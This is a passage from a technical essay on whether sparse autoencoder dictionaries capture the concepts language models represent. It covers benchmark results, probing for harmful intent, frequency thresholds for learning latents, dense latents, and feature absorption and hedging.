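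The datasets also fall into related groups, such as three New York boroughs, three US states, three time zones and three cancers. A dictionary that handles Florida badly will probably handle Texas badly too, so the list contains less information than 113 independently chosen concepts would. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is too narrow for this list even before accounting for any selection bias.

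*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard benchmark in the field, uses a much shorter list of labeled concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained and tested more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, using sparse probes with only one, two or five latents. According to Chanin, who has audited the benchmark's reliability, the probing test has five datasets, on attributes such as language and profession, and a later version added the 113 from Kantamneni and colleagues. Several of the benchmark's other tests also need labels, which cover spelling, professions and demographics.

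The result looks much better for dictionaries because the baseline is weaker. Every SAE clearly beat a probe that could use the same number of individual activation dimensions, which scored 0.65. This shows that latents line up with the tested attributes better than the raw coordinates do, but a linear probe on all the dimensions is a far stronger baseline. Two tests on similar concepts can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether SAEs work, depending on the baseline.

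Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labeled concepts are a small part of what language models encode, and that these tests examine only a fraction of each dictionary's latents. They also found that the tests based on labels gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, probably because that model represents things like professions only weakly. If so, the first premise of the inference, that the model represents the tested concept, fails, and a low score may reflect the model rather than the dictionary. The two lists are also not independent samples, because seven of the 113 datasets, on product reviews, programming languages and news topics, came from an earlier release of the benchmark.

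### Concepts taken from a dictionary's own descriptions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts for each of four dictionaries. It sampled the concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions that language models have written for the latents of Gemma Scope, Google's collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. A concept could be selected only if some latent had seemed to represent it, so a concept that the dictionary missed entirely could be selected only through a wrong description.

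This biases the sample toward the dictionary as much as possible. If all the descriptions were accurate, every concept on the list would have a dedicated latent, and the measured coverage would be 100 percent whether the dictionary was good or bad. The test can still measure how well latents match their descriptions.

They lived up to them poorly. For each concept, Wu and colleagues collected 72 texts with the concept, which a language model wrote to order, and 72 without it. They used these for training and about 72 more texts for evaluation. Some of the evaluation texts were deliberately misleading, with a related word in an unrelated sense. They also tested steering, in which an experimenter pushes the model's activations along a direction while it writes, and a second model rates the result from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept. The averages over the four dictionaries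 were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first method subtracts the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive ones and uses the result as a direction. It beat the described latents on both tasks. In detection, however, about 90 percent of the difference disappears when the experimenter chooses the latent using the training labels. Most of the detection failure therefore came from matching descriptions to latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found, for example, a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers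 and scientific authors.

Someone who searches a dictionary by its descriptions would not find that latent, even though the dictionary contains it. Bad descriptions are more worrying for discovery than for probing, because an unknown concept has no labels to correct the choice of latent. Reading the texts on which the latent fires could still reveal the concept.

The score of 0.917 is only slightly higher than the 0.914 from counting words. Most concepts could evidently be identified from the vocabulary of the generated texts, so a latent that responds to a few telltale words could score well without responding to the concept. Wu and colleagues also point out that the descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss high-level abstractions, and that this partly explains the poor results for SAEs.

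In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) narrowed the gap in steering. They replaced the descriptions with tags that people had put on their own posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They measured how well the share of tokens on which a latent fires predicts a tag. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs of tag and latent. On several forums, steering with these latents scored roughly 0.6, compared with less than 0.2 for the original SAE results on the same model. The new scores are about as high as the one Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still lower than those for prompting.

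This is good evidence that some latents can control a model far better than the earlier averages suggested. But it can't be used to judge coverage, because a tag that no latent matched well could not be among the 50 best pairs. A good part of the improvement probably comes from being free to discard concepts. Wu and colleagues had also used labels to choose latents, but they needed a latent for every concept on their list, and choosing them this way did not improve steering at all.

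The comparison with LoRA also uses scores from two different concept lists. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier benchmark, which used its own concepts, but they reran prompting on the tags, and its score rose too. Short tags such as "baseball" may be easier for every method. However, they note that when outputs were rated only for the presence of the concept, SAE steering nearly matched prompting on tags but stayed well behind it on randomly chosen Neuronpedia descriptions. They also suggest that the 50-post minimum may favor topics that were common in the SAE's training data, which would add a bias toward frequent concepts on top of the selection by match.

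### One concept chosen for its importance

Smith and colleagues picked harmful intent because people care about detecting it and because they thought SAEs might have an advantage there. Their training data paired harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark with ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model past its refusals, to some harmful requests. They also rewrote some requests to keep the alarming words but make the request innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test data used different sources, jailbreaks and rewrites, such as asking for synonyms of the key words. To do well on all of this, a classifier had to track what the user wanted.

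The linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training set. A probe with about 20 latents fitted it and was nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. After the SAE was trained further on chat data, the best single latents came close to the linear probe in some cases.

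A test on one concept cannot support an estimate of coverage, but the choice of concept was still not neutral. Harmful intent is a category that matters to people, and they drew its boundary for reasons of policy. The regular expressions that Smith and colleagues mention among the few successes are at the other extreme, because anyone can recognize one from its form. They interpret the results of Kantamneni and colleagues in a similar way, saying that sparse probes did better on simple datasets for which the SAE had one highly relevant latent, and worse on subtle ones.

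### Errors in the labels

Some recorded failures are due to faults in the data. CoLA, one of the 113 datasets, contains sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but its AUC was a mediocre 0.76. When they looked at sentences where the latent contradicted the labels, many of the labels seemed wrong. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the dataset's label on 25 percent. On those sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than the linear probe. The probes had presumably learned some of the dataset's mistakes. The majority vote of three language models is an imperfect standard, but the latent's score was lower partly because it was right on sentences that were labeled wrong.

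Errors can also create false successes. One latent distinguished human text from text by an older ChatGPT model with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period, and the human texts in a space. A latent for strings of numbers scored 0.78 at identifying headlines from the Obama administration. Judged by these scores alone, the dictionary would seem to have captured both concepts fairly well. Smith and colleagues found a similar flaw in an early version of their data, where a latent for question marks did very well because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Before the final comparison, they removed such clues, which had also helped the linear probe.

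### Is a feature missing from the dictionary?

If the labels are sound, the most obvious explanation for a failure is that the dictionary lacks or distorts the model's feature for the concept. This fits the results on unfamiliar harmful-intent prompts, where the reconstruction lost information. But a single latent also failed on familiar prompts, where the reconstruction lost almost nothing. There, the dictionary had divided the information among many latents.

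If missing entries were the main problem, larger dictionaries should also do better. Kantamneni and colleagues tried dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents and found that size made little difference to probe performance. A larger dictionary may add missing concepts but split others into pieces, so the two effects could cancel. The researchers also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. This suggests that ordinary improvements in training may not close the gap soon, though all eight designs could miss the same concepts.

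Sparsity had a clearer effect. Probes did better on dictionaries that let more latents fire at once, and better still when the probe could use more latents. We would expect this if the labeled concepts were spread over several latents, but it does not show whether the dictionary split a single feature of the model or the model already had several features.

### Is the human category one feature?

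The second possibility is that the model has no single feature that matches the category. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Someone who regards the two phrases as one concept will call this a failure of recall. But the probing score would be the same if the model had a separate feature for the English phrase, in which case the latent would be accurate and the person's category would be too broad.

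A linear probe's success does not settle the question, because the direction that best detects a category may have little to do with how the model uses it. Wu and colleagues found that linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, behind even the described latents. Difference in means, however, steered better than those latents. For some of these concepts, then, the chosen latent does seem to miss a direction that influences the model in the intended way, so the second explanation cannot explain every case.

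A commenter in the same discussion as Marks proposed a version of this explanation in which the model has a feature that is close to the human category but slightly different. The commenter called it "schmarmful intent" and imagined that it had a correlation of 0.98 with the human labels for harmful intent. If each concept applies to about half of the prompts, the two disagree on 1 percent of them, and a latent that captured the model's concept perfectly would have an AUC of 0.99 on the human labels. If the unfamiliar test set contained more borderline cases, so that the two disagreed on 5 percent, the AUC would fall to 0.95. The latent would then score clearly below a linear probe even though it matched the model's concept perfectly.

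The commenter thought interpretability researchers should focus on the model's version of a concept, because it better predicts what the model will do. The commenter proposed testing how well a latent predicts the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt, instead of how well it predicts human labels. A latent for the model's version should do well on that test even if it does worse on the labels.

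One difficulty for this view is that a linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts, as the labelers defined them, almost perfectly, even with jailbreaks it had never seen. Smith and colleagues remark that this would be surprising if harmful intent were just a vague concept that depended on the labelers' values. The model's activations must contain the information needed to draw the labelers' boundary, but that information could be spread across many features, each only roughly aligned with the boundary. In that case, a dictionary that found all of them would still fail the single-latent test.

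### Did the probe have an unfair advantage?

The same commenter pointed out that a sparse probe can learn roughly a subset of what a linear probe can. A linear probe can fit its direction to the labelers' definition, while a sparse probe has to combine directions that the SAE learned without labels. On familiar data with plenty of labels, we should therefore expect the linear probe to beat a sparse probe on any imperfect dictionary, so we can learn very little from the sparse probe losing by a small margin.

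Sparse probes were expected to generalize better because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Marks thought that the experiment mainly tested this hypothesis about classifiers, and that even a perfect decomposition might not produce the best probes. If so, the negative result is evidence against a hoped-for use of interpretability in general, and hardly against SAEs in particular. Smith and colleagues had a similar doubt. They noted that a dictionary's latents for accidental patterns may be just as good as its latents for the real signal, in which case selecting latents by how well they separate the training data would not favor the right ones. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise concede that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage.

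Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tried an automated version of this on three of their tasks. They had one language model describe the top eight latents and another rank them by relevance to the task, then dropped the least relevant. On two tasks, this raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change of data had lowered it. One of the two was the "living room" task, where the main remaining problem was that the probe's most relevant latent did not work in French, which removing other latents could not fix, even if a person chose them.

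Nanda would have been content if sparse probes had come close to linear ones, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The advantage of supervision does not fully answer this argument, because it explains why a linear probe should win but not why a 20-latent probe that was nearly perfect on familiar prompts should fall well behind on unfamiliar ones. Labels help a linear probe least when there are only a handful of training examples, yet sparse probes still did not win on average when Kantamneni and colleagues cut the data to that size. Nanda also said that the team's more pessimistic view of SAEs came from several failed applications and known flaws, such as missing features and low sensitivity, as well as from this experiment.

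For harmful intent, a combination of the explanations is most likely, as Smith and colleagues guessed. The dictionary dropped some relevant information, and the need for many latents even on familiar prompts suggests that the category is also a composite or that the SAE split it up. If Marks is right, the size of the loss does not measure the share of the model's features that the dictionary lacks.

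To measure the margin by which a perfect dictionary would lose, researchers need a system whose features they already know. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest repeating the probing tests on models trained to play board games, where the rules and the board position provide at least some of those features.

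## How often a concept occurs and whether a dictionary learns it

The invented example with common, middling and rare concepts assumed that dictionaries miss rare concepts more often. Researchers were able to measure this effect on a real model because it is easy to count how often a name occurs in a body of text.

### Boroughs, elements and cities

Templeton and colleagues made the best-known measurement in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. In their test for dedicated latents, a human rater judges descriptions of the five latents that fire most strongly on a concept's name. Checking only five latents, whatever the dictionary's size, limits the chance matches that affect searches through a whole dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that even untrained dictionaries matched labeled image concepts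 increasingly well as they grew from 128 to 4,096 latents.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. The model's ignorance can't explain the missing latents. However, several broader features could together pick out a borough, as with New York City in the toy example, so the 60 percent counts only boroughs with a dedicated latent.

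To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the dictionary's training data. This count is crude because it includes other uses of the same word, such as "lead" as a verb, which makes that element look more common than it is.

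Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, and rare or absent ones did not. When frequency is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the share of concepts with a latent follows an S-shaped curve, rising from close to zero for the rarest concepts to near one for the most common. The curve's midpoint fell at a similar frequency in all four categories. In larger dictionaries the curve shifted toward rarer concepts, and its midpoint was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

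| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Live latents | One over the live count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

A concept that occurs a little less often than once in 12 million tokens, or about 83 times per billion, has roughly an even chance of a latent in the largest dictionary. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is about 83 times rarer, so by the same rule a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to include it. If 65 percent of the latents were dead again, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion entries. It would also need more training data. If an SAE needed 1,000 occurrences of a concept to learn it (an invented number), it would have to train on 12 billion tokens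 to learn a concept that occurs once in 12 million, and on a trillion to learn one that occurs once in a billion.

This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, which cover only a twelvefold range of live latents. The number of live latents in the largest dictionary is also uncertain. A latent that fires at random on one token in 12 million has a 43 percent chance of not firing in 10 million tokens, and it would then count as dead.

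The study doesn't show whether a concept's frequency matters in the model's training text, the dictionary's, or both. Claude 3 Sonnet and its dictionaries were trained on very similar mixtures of text, so a concept that was rare for one was rare for the other. A latent could be missing because the dictionary had too few examples or because the model represents the concept weakly. The dictionary's training text probably matters to some extent, since training the dictionary further on chat data improved the harmful-intent probes of Smith and colleagues without any change to the model.

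### Why training favors common concepts

An SAE's training loss is an average over tokens, so a concept that occurs on few tokens contributes little to it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what follows in a simplified model where each feature is either present or absent. When a feature is present, it costs 1 if the dictionary has no latent for it and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. For a feature that occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a latent therefore lowers the average loss by

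$$p\,(1 - \lambda)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for a feature that occurs on one token in a thousand lowers the loss by 0.0009, and one for a feature that occurs on one token in ten million lowers it by 0.00000009. So $N$ latents lower the loss most when they represent the $N$ most common features, one each.

This would explain a threshold near $1/N$ if feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item occurs about $1/n$ times as often as the most common one. If the most common feature is present on nearly every token, the $N$th is present on about one token in $N$, and rarer features have no latent. Templeton and colleagues also suggest a connection with Zipf's law, but call it speculative.

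A dictionary may also use extra latents on common features instead of learning rarer ones. Some features vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and Michaud and colleagues found in toy experiments that an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more, narrowly tuned latents. In a simulation where the most common feature was continuous in this way, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in real models. The answer depends on how steeply feature frequencies fall and on the shape of the continuous features. When their toy features also varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss, so the problem may be mild in practice.

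A shortage of latents can't fully explain missing concepts, because about 22 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary never fired in the sample, while many London boroughs had no latent. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, describe a second mechanism that could leave out rare concepts even when latents are available. The gradient, which determines how far each training step moves a latent's direction, is proportional to how often the feature occurs. Under plain gradient descent, a latent for a feature on one token in a million therefore learns a thousand times more slowly than one for a feature on one token in a thousand. Most SAEs use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the steps and narrows this gap. But in an idealized analysis with Zipf-like frequencies, the least common feature was still learned more slowly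 than the most common one, by a factor of at least the square root of their frequency ratio.

If latents are scarce, the dictionary has to grow, but if learning is slow, more data or a different update rule could help without enlarging it. Vafaii and colleagues built a dictionary called BeFOND whose update rule is designed to cancel the effect of frequency, and on synthetic data it recovered rare features better than the usual designs. They also trained it on activations from Gemma 2 2B and scored the best single latent for each of the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. As BeFOND grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, its average accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789, while two common designs gained only about 0.006 each.

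All of these dictionaries were trained on 50 million tokens, in which a concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears only about 50 times, so slow learning of rare features should matter. However, the scores are averages over all 113 datasets, with no breakdown by frequency, and BeFOND also selects active latents differently, so the gain on the real model may have little to do with rare concepts.

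Other recent evidence is more limited. The image study with the untrained baselines also looked at labeled attributes in a collection of bird photographs. For "purple underparts", none of the four images retrieved with the matched latent showed the attribute. The study attributes this to how few birds in the collection have purple underparts, but this is a single example. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, still lists how much SAEs miss as an open problem.

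### Are labeled concepts more common than unknown ones?

One reason to expect labeled concepts to be more common than unknown ones is that testing a concept requires examples, which are easier to find when the concept is common. To collect 100 natural examples of a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, researchers would have to search about 100 billion tokens. Examples of phrases such as "credit card" and "blood pressure", which are in the 113 datasets, require far less searching.

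But rare concepts are likely to be underrepresented mainly in datasets that people assembled from existing text. The periodic table, by contrast, includes elements that hardly anyone writes about, and Templeton and colleagues deliberately chose names with a wide range of frequencies. Researchers can also have a language model write the examples, as Wu and colleagues did, which lets them include concepts that are rare in ordinary text.

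Unknown concepts may include an enormous number of rare ones. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah pointed out that the largest Claude dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighborhoods, while the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah guessed that each neighborhood contains at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found. The missing features could be the vast majority, and some could be too rare for any current method to find. The estimate assumes that the model has a feature for each thing it has information about, which is doubtful for the same reason as with the boroughs.

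Suppose the estimate is right anyway and there are 1.2 billion features with Zipf frequencies, of which a dictionary has found exactly the 12 million most common. The dictionary then covers 1 percent of the features but about 79 percent of all occurrences, because the sum of $1/n$ is about 16.9 up to 12 million and 21.5 up to 1.2 billion. A test on common labeled concepts could give a score near 100 percent, which would overstate the share of occurrences moderately and the share of features a hundredfold.

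### Features that fire almost all the time

Some features are so common that people have never thought to name them. Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond to a particular position in a list, whatever the list contains, and others that respond to elements of code syntax. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied "dense" latents, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these latents were by-products of training, because the texts they fire on often have nothing obvious in common.

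To test this, Sun and colleagues took a dictionary for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. If dense latents were only an artifact of the training method, they should have appeared in both new dictionaries.

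Some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others respond to content words, such as nouns and verbs, rather than to words like "the". At the layer tested, 21 latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a certain letter, and a few others affect how confident the model's predictions are.

One kind of dense latent seems to stand for whatever the current text is about. One pair of these latents tracked casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model along either direction, a second language model could usually identify which of the two it was from examples in the same text. It classified 4 percent of cases as unclear with those examples, and 71 percent with examples from other texts. A labeled dataset would probably miss such a feature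 because it has no fixed meaning to label. However, Sun and colleagues have explained less than half of the dense latents, and they think some may be noisy mixtures of rarer features.

These dense features hardly affect the comparison between labeled and unknown concepts if each feature is counted once, but they matter far more if features are weighted by how often they occur. The 21 letter latents were a fifth of the dense latents at that layer, so about 100 of the dictionary's roughly 16,000 latents were dense. Since each dense latent fires on more than a tenth of tokens, at least ten of them are active on an average token.

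Some very common concepts do have names. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for latents that are specific to one language and fire on more than 10 percent of the tokens in that language's texts. A latent specific to Finnish, for example, could fire rarely in a mostly English collection and often in a Finnish one. A concept's frequency therefore depends on the texts used to measure it, and an auditor's texts may differ a lot from those used to train the dictionary.

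### Dictionaries without dense latents

Smith and colleagues studied dense latents because many seemed uninterpretable. They found that a common sparsity penalty, which counts active latents, does little to prevent them. The penalty depends only on the average firing frequency, so it is the same for two latents that each fire on 10 percent of tokens as for one that fires on 19 percent and one that fires on 1 percent. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which removed most dense latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

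When Smith and colleagues weighted each latent's interpretability score by how often the latent fires, dictionaries with the new penalty tended to score better than those with the standard one, but there was no clear pattern when all latents had equal weight. They were also unsure that removing dense latents was a good idea, because those latents might represent something meaningful, or the penalty might just split them into several less frequent latents that are equally hard to interpret.

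Google has since adopted a version of this approach. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google trained all the models in that release with a frequency penalty. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version can eliminate every latent that fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. They also found that more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable. If Gemma 3 has constantly active features like those that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2, these dictionaries can't have a single latent that fires whenever such a feature is present. The chance that a dictionary learns a feature would then rise with frequency, as in the Claude study, but fall for the most common features. Testing only rare and moderately common labeled concepts would not reveal that drop.

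### Concepts that a single word does not express

Templeton and colleagues had to count how often each concept occurs, so they chose concepts that a single word with few other meanings can express. Since the threshold was similar for elements, cities, animals and foods, it may well apply to other concrete nouns, such as rivers or musical instruments. There is much less reason to expect it to hold for sarcasm. Sarcastic remarks rarely contain the word "sarcasm", so searching for that word would badly undercount them.

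A concept that takes many forms may not have a single relevant frequency. For example, requests for help with phishing and with making a weapon both express harmful intent. If a dictionary learns a latent for each kind of request rather than one for the whole category, the rarest kinds could go without a latent even if harmful requests as a whole were common. One-word concepts may also be easier to learn than other concepts of the same frequency, since a latent can respond to the word itself. If so, the $1/N$ rule is too optimistic for most abstract concepts, including many that an auditor would care about.

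Frequency also explains little about why dictionaries fail on labeled concepts. If the rule holds for the model that Kantamneni and colleagues tested, and most of the latents were live, their largest dictionary should have had latents for concepts about 60 times rarer than their smallest did. But probes on the largest dictionary did little better than probes on the smallest.

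## Why hierarchy and geometry can make a named concept harder to capture

A larger dictionary can contain more concepts and still capture a particular one less well. As it gains latents for specific things, such as individual words, those latents can replace a more general latent on some of the inputs it used to cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this failure "feature absorption" and studied it using the first letter of a word, a concept that is unusually easy to check.

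### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the latent most closely aligned with each probe. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead.

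The reconstruction still contained the letter. Latent 1085's direction includes a small component of the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the letter direction in total. Switching it off damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the letter component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

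Sparsity rewards this arrangement. Let $f_1$ stand for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "short", two perpendicular directions of length 1. The word "short" produces the activation $f_1 + f_2$, and every other S word produces $f_1$ plus features of its own, which we can ignore. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder responds to | Decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
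| Specific latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On "short", the general latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, which is exact for every $\delta$. Other S words don't activate the specific latent, so their reconstruction doesn't change either. If $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with only the general one, the average total activity is

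$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

Raising $\delta$ therefore lowers the sparsity penalty without worsening reconstruction, until at $\delta = 1$ the general latent no longer fires on "short". Suppose 10 of every 100 S words are "short". Full absorption then cuts the total activity from 110 to 100 and the general latent's recall from 1 to 0.9. If the dictionary has absorbing latents for words that make up half of all S-word occurrences, recall falls to 0.5, while precision stays at 1.

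The derivation compares only solutions of this form, but trained dictionaries behaved the same way. An SAE recovered all four invented features when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. TopK-style dictionaries have no sparsity penalty, but they absorb too, because silencing one latent lets another fire that improves the reconstruction. When the strength of the general feature varied, or the specific feature occasionally occurred alone, absorption was partial and the general latent fired weakly instead of going silent.

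Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and none recognized first letters as well as the linear probe. Wider and sparser dictionaries showed more absorption. They counted a word as absorbed only if the probe got its letter right, all the main latents for the letter were inactive, and one other latent clearly supplied the letter to the model. Their count excludes partial absorption and absorption by several latents together, so it probably underestimates the total.

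### Splitting and hedging

Absorption leaves a general latent that fails to fire on some instances of its concept, while feature splitting leaves no general latent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation. Splitting is less of a problem if the parts are easy to identify. For the letter L, a sparse probe that could use the latents for capital and lowercase L performed much better than one restricted to a single latent.

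Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes another problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, traced to the reconstruction error. A dictionary with too few latents to represent two correlated features separately can reduce this error by mixing some of one feature into the latent for the other. In their simplest example, the dictionary has a single latent, a general feature appears on a quarter of inputs, and a specific feature appears on a fifth of those. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.05. Mixing in about a quarter as much of the specific feature lowers the error to about 0.038 (ignoring bias terms). The latent they trained had roughly this mixture.

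They tested for hedging in real models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing to train it. For comparison, they also continued training a copy without the added latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift as it lost that part. In one case, an older latent for the code that links web pages to style sheets lost a component to a new latent for the style sheets themselves. Hedging was far stronger in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents than in larger ones, but it was still present at 65,536.

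Probes on larger dictionaries did little better in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, perhaps partly because a small dictionary mixes a concept with its neighbors, while a large one assigns some of the concept's cases to other features. Nobody has measured how much either problem contributes to the gap on those 113 datasets.

### Are specific concepts safer than broad ones?

In the example, full absorption harms detection of "starts with S" but not of "short", because the latent for "short" still fires on every "short" and on nothing else. If broad concepts make up a larger share of test lists than of the unknown concepts, the lists will therefore overstate how often a dictionary fails on the unknown ones. Suppose a dictionary captures 40 percent of broad concepts and 80 percent of specific ones. It will score 52 percent on a labeled list that is 70 percent broad. If only 10 percent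 of unknown concepts are broad, it will capture 76 percent of them.

Some lists do lean toward broad concepts, such as sentiment, spam and hate speech, which each contain many more specific ones. But the 113 datasets also include specific phrases and facts about particular people or places, and many of the latent descriptions Wu and colleagues used concern individual words. The argument applies best to the failures on abstract categories such as harmful intent.

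It also applies only to specific concepts that have latents. A specific concept that is too rare for the dictionary to learn cannot absorb anything, but the dictionary misses it anyway. Absorption also harms both concepts under the direction criterion. The specific latent now points along $f_2 + f_1$, whose cosine similarity with $f_2$ is only 0.71, where 1 means the same direction. Steering with this latent would push the model toward words that start with S as well as toward "short".

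The unknown concepts that matter most to an auditor may be broad. A tendency to deceive could show up in negotiations, in code comments and in answers about the model's own abilities. If the dictionary has latents for some of these situations, a general deception latent could fail to fire in them. Chanin and colleagues give deceptive behavior as an example of where this would matter. Since dictionaries are more likely to have latents for common things, we would expect these failures to occur mainly on the most common forms of the behavior.

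As with other low-recall latents, this matters less for discovery than for certifying that a behavior is absent. The direction of the bias depends on how we weight the concepts. If we count them all equally, specific concepts almost certainly outnumber broad ones, since a category with ten members adds one broad concept and ten specific ones. If we weight them by possible harm, the broad ones could carry most of the weight, and the labeled categories would be a more representative sample than they first appear.

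### When the latents do not follow the human hierarchy

More recent measurements complicate the account of general and specific concepts. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the first-letter task on 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, using about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they found the most selective latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the letter's tokens. That latent matched the letter, by a similarly loose standard, in only 5 percent of cases. In 55 percent, it fired on almost all the letter's tokens but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. For example, the best latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The extra tokens were generally far more likely than others to have the letter in second position.

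These latents seem to track something like "the letter near the start", which is the kind of near match suggested for harmful intent. Some of the misses are also unrelated to absorption. The latents for B and M missed Indonesian verbs, but the linear probe also did badly on the missed tokens, so the model probably represents their first letters only weakly.

Absorption evidently requires only that two concepts overlap, not that they form a strict hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues examined 7,067 latents that had absorbed cases of a letter. Under a strict hierarchy, these latents should fire mostly where the general latent also fires, or at least mostly on words with that letter. None met the first condition, which absorption itself makes hard to meet, but about half of the tokens they fired on also fell outside such words. Many respond to a word together with its translations, such as "home",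 "hogar" and "hjem". These results agree with the toy experiment, where the specific feature sometimes occurred alone. A concept's breadth is therefore only a rough guide to its exposure to absorption. A fairly specific concept could also lose cases if other latents cover enough of them.

The amount of absorption depends heavily on how many latents may fire. In TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, when 40 latents could be active, the general latent fired in 41 percent of the cases where a specific latent did. This rose to 91 percent with 160 active latents and 99 percent with 640. At 640, however, the problem was low precision instead of low recall, because the general latent for one letter fired on at least half the tokens of about nine letters.

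### Concepts with a shape

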